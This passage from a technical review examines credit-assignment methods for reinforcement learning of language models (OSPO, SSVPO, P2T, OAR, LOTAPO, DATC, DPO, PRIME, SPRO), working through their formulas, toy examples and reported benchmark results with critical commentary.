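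That difference alone might explain the collapse. Measuring what a phrase adds requires two scores, one with the phrase and one without it. A query of eight phrases has 256 coalitions, which form 128 pairs for each phrase. A random sample of 16 coalitions contains, on average, about half a pair for each phrase. Many phrases would therefore have no measured contribution, however well the retriever handled the text. A fair test would score the same number of complete pairs in both cases.

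Nath and colleagues also tested the credits directly by comparing them, for 1,312 phrases, with each phrase's solo retrieval quality, which is the NDCG it achieves as a query on its own. The rank correlation was 0.289, compared with 0.078 for credits based on the retriever's attention weights. The correlation is modest, and part of it is built in because OSPO includes a phrase's solo score in the average that gives its credit. It also isn't clear that a higher correlation would be better. A phrase like "with a relaxed fit" may retrieve nothing relevant on its own but improve a query for trousers, and its credit should reflect that improvement.

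Some of OSPO's gain may come from reduced overfitting rather than accurate credit. GRPO reached a higher reward than OSPO during H&M training, 0.76 against 0.70, but did worse on test queries. Nath and colleagues interpret this as GRPO overfitting. If they are right, OSPO may work partly as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Randomly shuffling the credits among the phrases would separate the two explanations. If shuffled credits helped as much as real ones, accurate credit wouldn't explain the gain.

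When the retriever was changed after training, OSPO kept a clear lead over GRPO on ESCI. On H&M, OSPO scored 0.190 and GRPO 0.184, both below the 0.216 of an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Nath and colleagues report that OSPO took about 1.6 times as long as GRPO overall, although they also report that computing the credits adds only 5.8% to generation time. The 5.8% compares the 0.16 seconds needed to compute credits for one response with a generation time of 2.75 seconds. If that generation time covers all eight responses, as its label suggests, computing credits for all eight adds 47%, which is much closer to the overall slowdown.

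A second task used sentences instead of phrases. The model summarized a customer's tastes before predicting purchases, and a reward model scored the summaries. This reward model learned from pairs of complete summaries, so it had the weakness that Nath and colleagues criticize in SCAR's setting. The resulting contributions can be very unstable. In one example, a sentence ruling out swimwear and a sporty top lowered the score by 7.8 points when it followed the first five sentences, but raised it by 0.04 when it was placed before the last six. Averaging such numbers gives little information about the sentence's effect.

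OSPO's advantage was smaller in summarization than in search. An automatic judge preferred OSPO's summaries 49.1% of the time and GRPO's 42.5%. This fits the view that credits computed from fragments work best when fragments are a normal input, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### SSVPO: reordering the steps of a solution

When the reward checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, masking gives all the credit to the line that states that answer, as the section on SCAR showed. Methods for reasoning avoid this by estimating how likely the model is to succeed from a given point. VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, stops at an intermediate point, samples several continuations and averages their rewards. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) makes such estimates for longer segments, which takes fewer sampling points than estimating for single tokens and requires no separate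 value network.

Both methods keep the steps in their original order, so a step's contribution is the change in expected score when it is added to the steps before it. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods often fail to judge each step's importance fairly, especially in solutions that are only partly correct. It rearranges the steps into alternative chains and measures what each step contributes to them. It builds these chains with an "insertion MDP", a Markov decision process that inserts steps, and calls the resulting credits sequential Shapley values.

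A proof may need two independent cases, which the policy can write in either order. Say the model succeeds 20% of the time with neither case written, 40% with either one and 100% with both. Prefix differences then give 20 points to whichever case comes first and 60 to the other, while averaging over both orders gives each case 40. Symmetry seems right here because the order was arbitrary.

Now suppose the first step sets up an equation and the second solves it. The success rate is 20% at the start, 70% after the setup and 100% after the solution. The second step is useless without the first, so on its own it leaves the rate at 20%. Prefix differences give the steps 50 and 30 points. Averaging over both orders gives them 65 and 15, because in one order the solution comes before the setup. A precedence constraint would allow only the original order here and both orders in the proof, so it would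 handle both examples sensibly, but it would require a way to find out which steps depend on which.

Even in the proof, training on symmetric credits can cause a problem. Once the policy has written the first case, writing the second raises its chance of success by 60 points, but the second case's symmetric credit is only 40. This gap could make a worse continuation look better, as in the two-token example, so how the update uses the credits matters as much as whether they are fair.

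SSVPO uses sequential Shapley values as a new baseline for the advantage, and Li and colleagues report that this is consistent with PPO. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the token being chosen. Credits from a rearranged solution would normally depend on that token and on later steps, so the usual argument for baselines doesn't cover them unless the construction removes this dependence.

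Li and colleagues tested SSVPO on seven benchmarks against VinePPO, Segment Policy Optimization and methods that use only the final reward, including RLOO and GRPO. They report that it outperformed all of them, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6%, up to 18.1% fewer tokens and up to 1.6 times the reasoning efficiency of the standard methods. The comparison with VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization is the most informative about reordering, because both already assign credit within a solution.

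SSVPO shortens solutions by identifying reasoning steps with zero credit. Whether this is safe depends on the rule used to assign credit. In the three-sentence example, leave-one-out gives zero to both A and B, so deleting every sentence with zero credit would remove both the answer and its repetition. The ordinary Shapley value gives each of them 3.33, so both would stay. Requiring A to come before B gives zero only to B, the repetition, so only the unnecessary sentence would be deleted.

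## P2T: leave-one-out credit from a single gradient

Rules that average over many orders of arrival need many scores for every response. Leave-one-out credit needs only one extra score per span, the score of the response without that span. P2T (Process-to-Token) needs even less computation because it estimates the leave-one-out credits of all the tokens in a reasoning step from a single gradient. It then turns these credits into rewards that don't add up to the score and don't depend on whether a token helped or hurt. The reported results are good anyway, although some are hard to interpret.

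### What leave-one-out credit measures

The idea comes from multi-agent learning, where several agents act and the team receives one reward. A difference reward pays each agent the team's reward minus an amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own action. Deshmukh, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, describe a version that Wolpert and Tumer analyzed in 2002:

agent's reward = team reward − expected team reward if this agent chose again from its own policy

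Because the other agents' actions stay fixed, the subtracted amount is the same for all of the agent's options, so the option with the highest credit is also the best for the team. The subtraction also removes noise. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that each raise or lower the score by 1, a token's leave-one-out credit is its own 1 or −1, without the effects of the other 99. COMA, an algorithm from 2018, trains a second network to estimate such a baseline for agents that act at the same time.

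Each token can change what the policy writes next. For agents that act in a fixed order, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, among baselines that depend only on earlier actions, the expected reward just before the agent acts gives the clearest signal. The agent's average signal is then the expected reward after its action minus the expected reward before it, which is the prefix difference that He and colleagues derived for tokens. Leave-one-out credit on a finished response instead keeps the later text as it is, even if the policy wrote that text only because of the removed span.

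This is why redundant spans get zero credit, as the answer (A) and its repetition (B) did in the first section. Adding more copies doesn't help, because each copy gets zero as long as another remains.

The error comes from how leave-one-out handles the dividends from the first section. It gives each coalition's whole dividend to every member, while the Shapley value divides the dividend among them. A's credit is therefore 6 − 6 + 2 − 2 = 0. When spans work together, the same rule counts their joint value too many times, once for each span. The set-up and the punchline of the two-point joke each get 2 points, because removing either one ruins the joke.

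### One backward pass instead of one test per token

P2T starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the complete response. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence as the fall in the step's score when that token is replaced with a null token. The null token is the padding token, which normally fills unused space in a batch of texts. Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the text the same length.

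Measuring this directly would take one more run of the reward model for every token. P2T avoids the extra runs by using the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each of those numbers changes. If the score changed at a constant rate all the way from the real token to the null token, the influence would be:

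influence of token i ≈ gradient at token i · (embedding of token i − embedding of the null token)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. One backward pass through the reward model computes the gradients for all tokens.

The rate is rarely constant over such a large change. Suppose a token raises the reward model's internal score from 0 to 6, and the model converts that score into a probability. Replacing the token would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. P2T later divides each influence by the sum for the step, which corrects this error because the final conversion shrinks every token's estimate by the same factor. The division can't correct for flat regions deeper in the network that affect some tokens more than others.

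Redundant text produces one of these flat regions. If the output states the answer twice and the score levels off once the answer has appeared, a small change to either copy barely changes the score, so both gradients are close to zero.

### From influence to reward

Wu and colleagues don't use the influences as rewards directly. They take absolute values, divide by the total for the step, and use the resulting weights to increase the step's reward:

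reward of token i = step reward + η × weight of token i × step reward

The strength η is 0.5 by default. If each sentence in the three-sentence example is treated as a token in one step with a reward of 8, the exact leave-one-out credits are 0, 0 and 2. The weights are then 0, 0 and 1, and the rewards are 8, 8 and 12. All the extra credit goes to the caveat, which is worth nothing without an answer. The answer and its repetition still get the basic 8 points, but no extra credit, because each makes the other redundant.

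The token rewards add up to 28, although the step reward is 8. In general, the token rewards in a step with N tokens add up to (N + η) times the step reward. P2T multiplies each token's reward by a constant α and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole response. It doesn't sum later rewards into a reward-to-go, and a step's score depends only on the text up to the end of that step. Text in later steps therefore can't change a token's credit, which limits the problem that Shapley credit has with text written afterwards.

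Taking absolute values discards useful information. The next table compares three rules, with η = 0.5, for a good step with a reward of 4 and a bad step with a reward of −4. Each step has a helpful, an irrelevant and a harmful token, with influences of 3, 0 and −1 in the good step and 1, 0 and −3 in the bad one.

| Rule | Good step: helpful, irrelevant, harmful | Bad step: helpful, irrelevant, harmful |
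|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 5.5, 4, 4.5 | −4.5, −4, −5.5 |
| Signs kept | 5.5, 4, 3.5 | −3.5, −4, −5.5 |
| Softmax | 5.87, 4.09, 4.03 | −5.44, −4.53, −4.03 |

With absolute values, a harmful token in a good step receives more reward than an irrelevant one, and a helpful token in a bad step receives a larger penalty than an irrelevant one. Keeping the signs fixes both errors. The softmax rule, from the June 2026 conference version of the paper, produces worse errors because the helpful token gets the largest penalty in the bad step. In that version, Wu and colleagues also state that the token rewards add up exactly to the original reward, but their formula contradicts this. The October version, which uses absolute values, drops the claim.

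### What the experiments support

The main ablations trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The figures are average accuracies on seven benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per problem.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step rewards | 50.6 |
| P2T | 53.8 |
| P2T with signs kept | 52.6 |
| P2T, null token = average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
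| P2T, null token = all zeros | 51.4 |
| P2T, null token = end-of-turn marker | 50.3 |

Of the total gain of 5.8 points, 2.6 come from the step rewards and 3.2 from redistributing them within each step. Wu and colleagues also report gains over ordinary GRPO for other models, including from 26.4% to 35.8% for LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct and from 50.4% to 57.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Those comparisons don't separate the two sources, because P2T adds a process reward model that the baseline lacks.

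The choice of null token matters about as much as the redistribution itself. With the end-of-turn marker, P2T did slightly worse than plain step rewards. Wu and colleagues think this marker is a bad choice because it signals a finished response, which is related to what the reward model judges. But the reward model never processes a null token in P2T. The formula only uses the null token's embedding, which shifts each token's estimated influence. If the gradient multiplied by a token's embedding gives 2, the token's influence is 1 when the same product for the null token is 1, and −1 when it is 3. So the sign of a token's credit can depend on an arbitrary choice, which is one reason discarding signs might help.

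Wu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. With absolute values, the extra rewards in a step always add up to half the step reward, while with signed values they can add up to anything between minus half and plus half of its size. The absolute-value rule therefore keeps a limited form of efficiency, in that the step reward alone determines the total of the extra rewards.

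Full efficiency matters less here than in the earlier examples, where the credits were the policy's only reward and a wrong total gave the policy the wrong goal. In P2T, the final answer and the step rewards set the goal, and the influences only decide which tokens get somewhat larger updates. An error in the influences can slow training or push individual tokens the wrong way, but most of each token's reward doesn't depend on them.

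That makes the reported gain surprisingly large. The weights in a step sum to one, so with η at 0.5, the extra across all its tokens adds up to half of one token's base amount. In a step of 100 tokens, the average extra is 0.5%, and even a token with a tenth of the total influence gets only 5% more. Yet this raised accuracy by more than the step rewards did. Accuracy is 53.5% with η at 0.25 and 53.2% with η at 1. A few tokens might hold nearly all the influence in most steps, or some of the gain might be variation between training runs, for which the published tables include no estimate.

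The evidence about signs is weaker still. The June version reports 52.6 and 53.8 as a comparison between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path. The October version reports the same two figures as a comparison between signed and absolute influences. The individual models' benchmark accuracies also match across the two versions, even though the October version replaces the softmax with absolute values and raises the default α for the Qwen2.5 models from 0.1 to 1. It is therefore unclear which rule produced these results, and the claim that dropping the signs helps needs a new experiment.

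A second comparison used Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on mathematics and code, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. GRPO reached 33.5% and P2T 40.7%. Two methods that base token credit on probability ratios, which the next section explains, scored between them. PRIME compares a reward model trained alongside the policy with a reference model, and reached 36.0%. SPRO (*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) compares the policy itself with a reference model, and reached 38.4%.

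P2T scored highest on all six benchmarks, but it had more information. Its process reward model had already learned to judge individual steps, whereas PRIME trains its reward model on final answers alone and SPRO has no separate reward model. P2T's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its process reward model. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B setting, replacing that model with each of two others lowered accuracy to 52.4% and 50.0%. Giving the Eurus model plain step rewards would show how much of P2T's lead comes from dividing those rewards among tokens.

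### Two controls from a related method

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, OAR. As controls, they compared exact token replacement with a gradient estimate and tried random weights.

OAR replaces each token with the padding token and uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the policy's probabilities for its final answer change. This divergence can't be negative, so OAR also doesn't show whether a token helped. It then multiplies the response's advantage by token weights that average 1. Li and colleagues chose these weights over adding a bonus to the advantage because the total bonus would grow with the response's length and change the size of the update.

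With Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Weights | Accuracy (%) | Relative training time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 1.0 |
| Random | 51.1 | |
| Gradient estimate | 53.2 | 1.4 |
| Exact replacement | 53.7 | 4.2 |

The gradient estimate keeps most of the gain with a third of the compute, which supports the approximation behind P2T. Random weights bring no gain, so it matters which tokens get the larger updates.

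The strength of the redistribution matters too. OAR reduces the weights of tokens below a threshold and raises the others, up to three times the normal weight before rescaling. With well-chosen settings, the gradient version scored 78.1% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. Training became unstable and accuracy fell to 61.3% when it only boosted tokens, and accuracy was 70.1% when it only suppressed them. OAR changes the weights much more than P2T does, which makes it harder to understand how P2T gets a larger gain from such small changes.

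### LOTAPO: leaving out a whole search

A gradient is unnecessary when there are only a few spans. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions after at most three searches. Each span is a search turn, consisting of the model's reasoning, its query and the retrieved passages. LOTAPO replaces one turn at a time with a fixed placeholder and measures the drop in the policy's average log-probability for the tokens of the correct answer. This takes at most three extra evaluations per response, which made training only 3.7% slower than with a final reward alone.

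The closest competing method, IGPO, uses prefix differences, measuring how the probability of the correct answer changes immediately after each search. IGPO and LOTAPO can even assign credit of opposite signs to the same search. In one example, the task is to name the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*, and a search returns a passage about Sam-I-Am. The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.86 when the passage arrives, perhaps because another character is also a candidate. After further reasoning has distinguished the two characters, removing the search lowers the log-probability by 1.56. IGPO therefore penalizes the search, while LOTAPO rewards it.

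This is consistent with the earlier argument for prefix differences, which used the expected final score. That score would already include the value of later reasoning. IGPO instead uses the probability of answering correctly right away, which can be a poor substitute in the middle of a search.

LOTAPO then compresses extreme values and subtracts the average for all search turns in responses to the same question. This subtraction breaks the null player axiom. In two cases, searches with no effect on the answer received credits of 0.550 and −0.558. Zhu and colleagues add a gate that sets the credit to zero unless it has the same sign as the measured effect. They multiply the remaining credits by 0.5 and add them to the advantage of the whole response.

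They tested both ways of measuring credit with and without the gate. The figures are the average shares of exactly correct answers on seven question sets:

| Credit | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference (IGPO) | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out (LOTAPO) | 0.285 | 0.326 |

Switching to leave-one-out credit adds little by itself, while the gate adds 0.041 to LOTAPO. The gate removes credit from turns with no effect and cancels credits whose sign the subtraction has reversed. Both problems seem worth fixing, but the experiment can't show how much each fix contributes.

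Signs matter in LOTAPO, whereas P2T appears to do better without them. LOTAPO measures the effect of each removal directly, with the correct answer as its target, so its signs are probably more reliable than those of a gradient estimate that depends on the null token. LOTAPO still has the redundancy problem. If two searches find the same fact, removing either one changes little, so neither gets extra credit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model interactions between turns.

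### DATC: crediting the update instead of the token

Removing a token can change the score a lot even when training can barely raise that token's probability. Suppose a response names the right city, and the policy already gives that word a probability of 99%. Removing the word would ruin the answer, so its leave-one-out credit is high, but an update can raise its probability by at most one percentage point.

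Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, therefore ask how much an update at each position would improve the score. Their method, DATC, first uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how much better or worse each possible token would be at that position than the policy's average choice. This is P2T's formula with the average choice in place of the null token, which makes it a gradient version of Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward. DATC then calculates how making the chosen token more likely would change the probabilities of all the alternatives, and adds up the effects on the score.

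The formula is simple when there are only two possible tokens. If the policy gives the chosen token probability p, and the reward model rates it D points higher than the other one, then, apart from a common scale factor:

DATC credit = 2p(1 − p)² × D

The credit is 0.25D at a probability of 50% but only about 0.0002D at 99%, even though the chosen token is better than its alternative by the same amount in both cases.

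DATC multiplies this credit by the response's advantage and converts the results into weights with a softmax. In the main experiments, the weights range from 0.25 to 4 and average 1, and each one multiplies the advantage at its position. In a below-average response, the largest penalties go to tokens that training should make less likely. This avoids OSPO's error of giving the largest penalty to the phrase that helped most.

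Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, starting from both base and instruction-tuned versions. DATC had a higher average than GRPO on all four measures in all four settings, and took 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The size of the gain varied. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 37.4% to 49.6% for the Qwen base model but only from 72.8% to 73.7% for the instruction-tuned one. The second gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

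They also compared several rules on the Qwen base model:

| Method | Reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 7.0 |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6 |
| DATC, direction removed | −4.02 | 1.5 |

P2T did about as well as GRPO here, including in a human evaluation. Seven people chose the best of four responses to each of 120 prompts, and DATC won 65.0% of the prompts, GRPO 16.7%, P2T 15.0% and RED 3.3%. P2T and GRPO may have tied because P2T's extra rewards are small. This task has no separate steps to score, so if the weights sum to one over a whole response of several hundred tokens, the average token gets an extra reward of around 0.1%.

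RED's poor result is more surprising, since prefix differences are safe for training in theory. But this holds only if each token's update includes the rewards that follow it, and learning can still be slow if the reward model scores unfinished text inaccurately.

Shuffling DATC's weights within each response removed the whole gain, so the credits do identify useful positions. The last row tests something slightly different from P2T, so its disastrous result without direction need not conflict with P2T's. Without direction, the credit measures only how strongly the reward and the update could interact. Hu and colleagues still multiply it by the advantage, which is negative for below-average responses, so in those responses the positions with the weakest interaction get the largest penalties. A fairer test would use the absolute value of the advantage, so that strongly interacting positions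 got the largest updates in both good and bad responses.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether their calculation still works when one update changes many positions at once, as it does in a real network. In 100 batches, they compared the predicted advantage over GRPO with an estimate based on the actual change in the model's parameters. The rank correlation was 0.62, and DATC was ahead of GRPO in every batch. However, the prediction and the estimate both rely on the reward model's gradient, so the test can't show whether that gradient predicts the scores of newly written responses.

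DATC doesn't solve the redundancy problem either, because it takes the gradient at the finished response, where a second copy of the answer makes the first one seem unimportant. But DATC sets a minimum weight, so in the main experiments a redundant statement of the correct answer still gets at least a quarter of the update it would get from GRPO.

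## DPO and PRIME: credit from likelihood ratios

SCAR, OSPO and P2T estimate credit by removing or replacing text, and RED by scoring unfinished text. Log-ratio credit instead compares the probabilities that a trained model and the reference model from which its training started give to each token of the complete, unaltered response. A token's credit is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so one pass through each model gives the credits of all the tokens. The link between these ratios and the sequence score comes from the form of the best policy under a KL penalty.

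### From the best policy to token credits

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximize the policy's average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))

where r(y) is the score of response y, and π(y) and ref(y) are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The best policy is

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Using this formula, we can write the objective for any policy π as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

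Taking logarithms gives

β log(π\*(y) / ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

The log ratio of the whole response therefore equals its score minus a constant for the prompt. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

credit of a token = β log(π\*(token given the text before it) / ref(token given the text before it))

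Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each term measures. Their result uses the soft value of a prefix s:

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) given s]

The average E runs over the ways in which the reference model could complete s. For a finished response, V is just the score. The best policy gives the prefix s a probability of ref(s) × exp(V(s)/β) / Z. Dividing this probability for a prefix that includes the token by the probability for the prefix without it gives the token's probability under π\*, and therefore:

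credit of a token = V(text including the token) − V(text before it)

So log-ratio credit is a prefix difference that uses the soft value instead of RED's prefix score. Rafailov and colleagues write it slightly differently, treating the score as a reward on the last token and setting the value at the end to zero. In their version, it is easier to see that log-ratio credit is potential-based shaping.

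For example, suppose each response has two tokens, each either a or b, and the reference model produces all four responses equally often. Suppose also that β is 1 and that exp(r) is 1 for aa and ab, 2 for ba, and 4 for bb. The average of exp(r) is then 2 over all four responses, 1 over those that start with a, and 3 over those that start with b.

| Response | Score | First token's credit | Second token's credit | Sum |
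|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| ab | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| ba | 0.693 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 |
| bb | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 |

For bb, the credits are ln(3/2) and ln(4/3), which sum to ln 2. These match the log ratios of the two models' probabilities. The best policy starts with b with probability 3/4 and then writes a second b with probability 2/3, while the reference model does each with probability 1/2.

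The constant β sets where the soft value falls between the average and the best possible final score. In the earlier three-sentence example, suppose the response so far is the correct answer A, and the reference model is equally likely to finish with the repetition B, for a score of 6, or the caveat C, for a score of 8. The average is then 7 and the best is 8. With β at 1, the soft value is 7.43. It approaches 7 as β grows and 8 as β shrinks. These limits are the two potentials from the discussion of shaping, the expected final score and the best achievable one, except that the expectation here is under the reference model instead of the current policy.

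With the soft value at 7.43, log-ratio credit is −1.43 for the repetition and 0.57 for the caveat. RED's prefix differences would be 0 and 2. The caveat scores 2 points higher under both rules, and only that difference matters for training, but log-ratio credit also penalizes the repetition for using up a chance to write something better.

### Which axioms log-ratio credit keeps

At the optimum, the credits add up to the sequence score minus the soft value of the prompt, whereas the efficiency axiom would subtract the score of the empty response. Both subtracted terms are constant for a given prompt, so the same response has the highest total either way.

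The null player axiom holds in terms of the soft value, so a token that leaves the soft value unchanged, such as the second token of aa, gets zero credit. A masking test can give a different result. If a tokenizer splits a word in two and the reference model always writes the second half after the first, both models give the second half a probability of 1, and it gets zero credit even though masking it might ruin the sentence. Conversely, a word such as "however" may contribute nothing to the finished text and still get credit because it made a correction more likely.

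Symmetry fails, as it does for any prefix difference, because the order of the text matters. There are also no coalitions in which to compare two spans. But unlike Shapley credits, these credits don't depend on how the text is divided, because a span's credit is always the sum of its tokens' credits.

Linearity fails too, because the soft value involves an exponential and a logarithm. If all the scores in the two-token example double and β stays at 1, the credits of bb rise from 0.405 and 0.288 to 0.598 and 0.470, so neither doubles. If β doubles as well, both credits double exactly. A developer can therefore change the units of the scores safely by rescaling β to match, but the credits for a mixture of helpfulness and safety scores are not the same mixture of the separate credits.

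In theory, these credits are attractive for training because they ignore later text and need no scores for fragments. But computing them requires π\*, the policy that training is supposed to find, and a developer who already had π\* would not need the credits. In practice, the numerator comes from an imperfect model, so the credits equal changes in soft value only to the extent that this model is optimal for the intended score.

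### What preference pairs determine

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the probability that a rater prefers one response to another and replaces each score with the log ratio of the whole response. The constant β log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training raises the chosen response's log ratio relative to the rejected one's. The resulting model's log ratios are called its implicit reward.

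The first section showed that raters' comparisons can't determine token credits, even when the score of every complete response is known. Log ratios remove this ambiguity because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of each token. A model with the right total for every response would therefore also have the right credit for every token. Shifting credit between tokens would make the next-token probabilities stop summing to one.

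Real training covers only a few responses per prompt, so the division of credit among tokens is again not uniquely determined. Suppose the data for the two-token example consist only of comparisons between bb and aa, whose scores differ by ln 4. A model that starts with b 80% of the time and then picks the second token at random fits this difference exactly. So does a model that picks the first token at random and then repeats it 80% of the time after b and 20% of the time after a. The first model gives all the credit for bb, 0.47, to the first token, while the second gives it all to the second token.

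Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that leave both the preferences and the best policy the same. They also point out that every language model is optimal for some reward function. Neither result implies that a trained model's log ratios match what the raters valued.

Rafailov and colleagues' evidence that the credits are sensible is mostly visual. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The log ratios stood out at the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere. The second error was still visible even though it came after the first. This is encouraging, but a figure that contradicts the post is easier to notice than,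 say, the step at which a proof fails. Rafailov and colleagues also call for a larger study.

They also tested the model with beam search, which extends several likely partial responses at once and keeps the best. If the log ratios were exact, choosing text by its probability under the trained model would mean searching for a high score while also taking the reference model's preferences into account. On 256 prompts, a search with five beams raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10% to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that a wider search finds responses that the implicit reward overrates.

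Ordinary text tends to get slightly negative credit, so an auditor shouldn't read a small negative number as a sign of a mistake. Averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, the credit at any position is −β times the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one, so the average is never positive. In the two-token example, the first token's average credit is −0.144. Rafailov and colleagues use the same identity to explain why DPO often makes even the chosen responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble the model's own text, which must lose log probability on average.

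### PRIME: log ratios from right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming tasks, each response is labelled right or wrong instead of being compared with another. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains log ratios from such labels. A logistic function turns the log ratio of the whole response into a probability that the answer is right, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, compares this probability with the label. The trained model then provides credits for single tokens or steps without needing labels for them. In tests that used the scores to choose among sampled solutions, adding step labels to the training data did not improve results further.

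In the same experiments, the models that were better at choosing solutions were not better at writing them, and the only one that improved as a policy was the worst at choosing. This differs from the theoretical optimum, where the model whose log ratios give exact credits is also the best policy.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought these credits into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. It starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference. All the credits are therefore zero at first. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers. PRIME discards prompts that are too easy or too hard, computes the token credits with β at 0.05, and updates the reward model on the new labels. It then updates the policy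 using

advantage at token t = sum over the tokens from t to the end of (credit − average credit per token in the other responses) + (outcome reward − average outcome reward of the other responses)

Updating the reward model during training was essential. A frozen reward model, trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses, was good at telling right answers from wrong ones at first but got worse as the policy changed, while reward models updated during training got better. Initializing the reward model from the plain fine-tuned model also worked better than initializing it from the specially trained one, perhaps because the policy and the reward model then started with the same behavior.

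Cui and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps, they had these results:

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME credits |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME helps in every row. The size of the gain is less certain, because the RLOO version with PRIME scored 36.8 at step 80 and 36.5 at step 160 before jumping to 41.0.

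It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from distinguishing between tokens. Cui and colleagues tried using the log ratios as a value function, which subtracts the credits before token t from the outcome reward. The normal version adds the credits from t onwards to the outcome reward. The two differ only by the sum of all the credits, which is the same for every token in the response. The value version averaged 36.6, and the normal version, in its simplest form (REINFORCE), averaged 37.8. Cui and colleagues conclude that the log ratios work better as rewards than as values. But the part that varies from token to token is identical in both versions, so the extra 1.2 points must come from the sum of the credits, which acts as a second score for the whole response, or from chance.

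PRIME's baseline also introduces a length bias, because the formula subtracts an average credit once for every remaining token. If the average is −0.001, a continuation with 100 more tokens gains 0.1 for its length alone, while a positive average penalizes longer continuations.

Training on labels also loses the cancellation that helps DPO. The reward model's probabilities must sum to one, so it can't raise the log ratios of all correct responses to an easy prompt much. If the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time, the average log ratio of its correct responses is at most β ln(1/0.9), or 0.005 with PRIME's β. The logistic function then gives a predicted 50.1% chance of being correct. To fit the labels better, the reward model has to favor the correct responses it was trained on over other correct ones. Leaving out easy prompts reduces this problem, and comparing only responses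 to the same prompt makes the missing constant matter less for the policy.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids the missing constant by returning to pairwise comparisons, here between complete attempts. It gives log-ratio credit to each action of an agent that browses a shopping site or solves a visual puzzle, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. It describes PRIME as limited to binary outcomes, although Cui and colleagues also used the fraction of tests a program passed.

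### SPRO: the policy as its own reward model

PRIME's extra model slows training. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* reports that one training step took 1,068 seconds with PRIME and 272 with GRPO. The paper's own method, SPRO, took 228 seconds because its responses are shorter and it has no separate reward model. It uses the current policy in the numerator of the log ratio instead.

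The justification is that every language model is optimal for some reward function. That is also true of a policy that has learned bad habits, so it doesn't show that the ratios reflect correct reasoning. The ordinary KL penalty gives each token a reward of −β times this same log ratio, whereas SPRO, as written, adds the log ratio with a plus sign. A token that has become more likely since training began therefore gets a bonus, and only the outcome reward can correct the policy if the change was a mistake.

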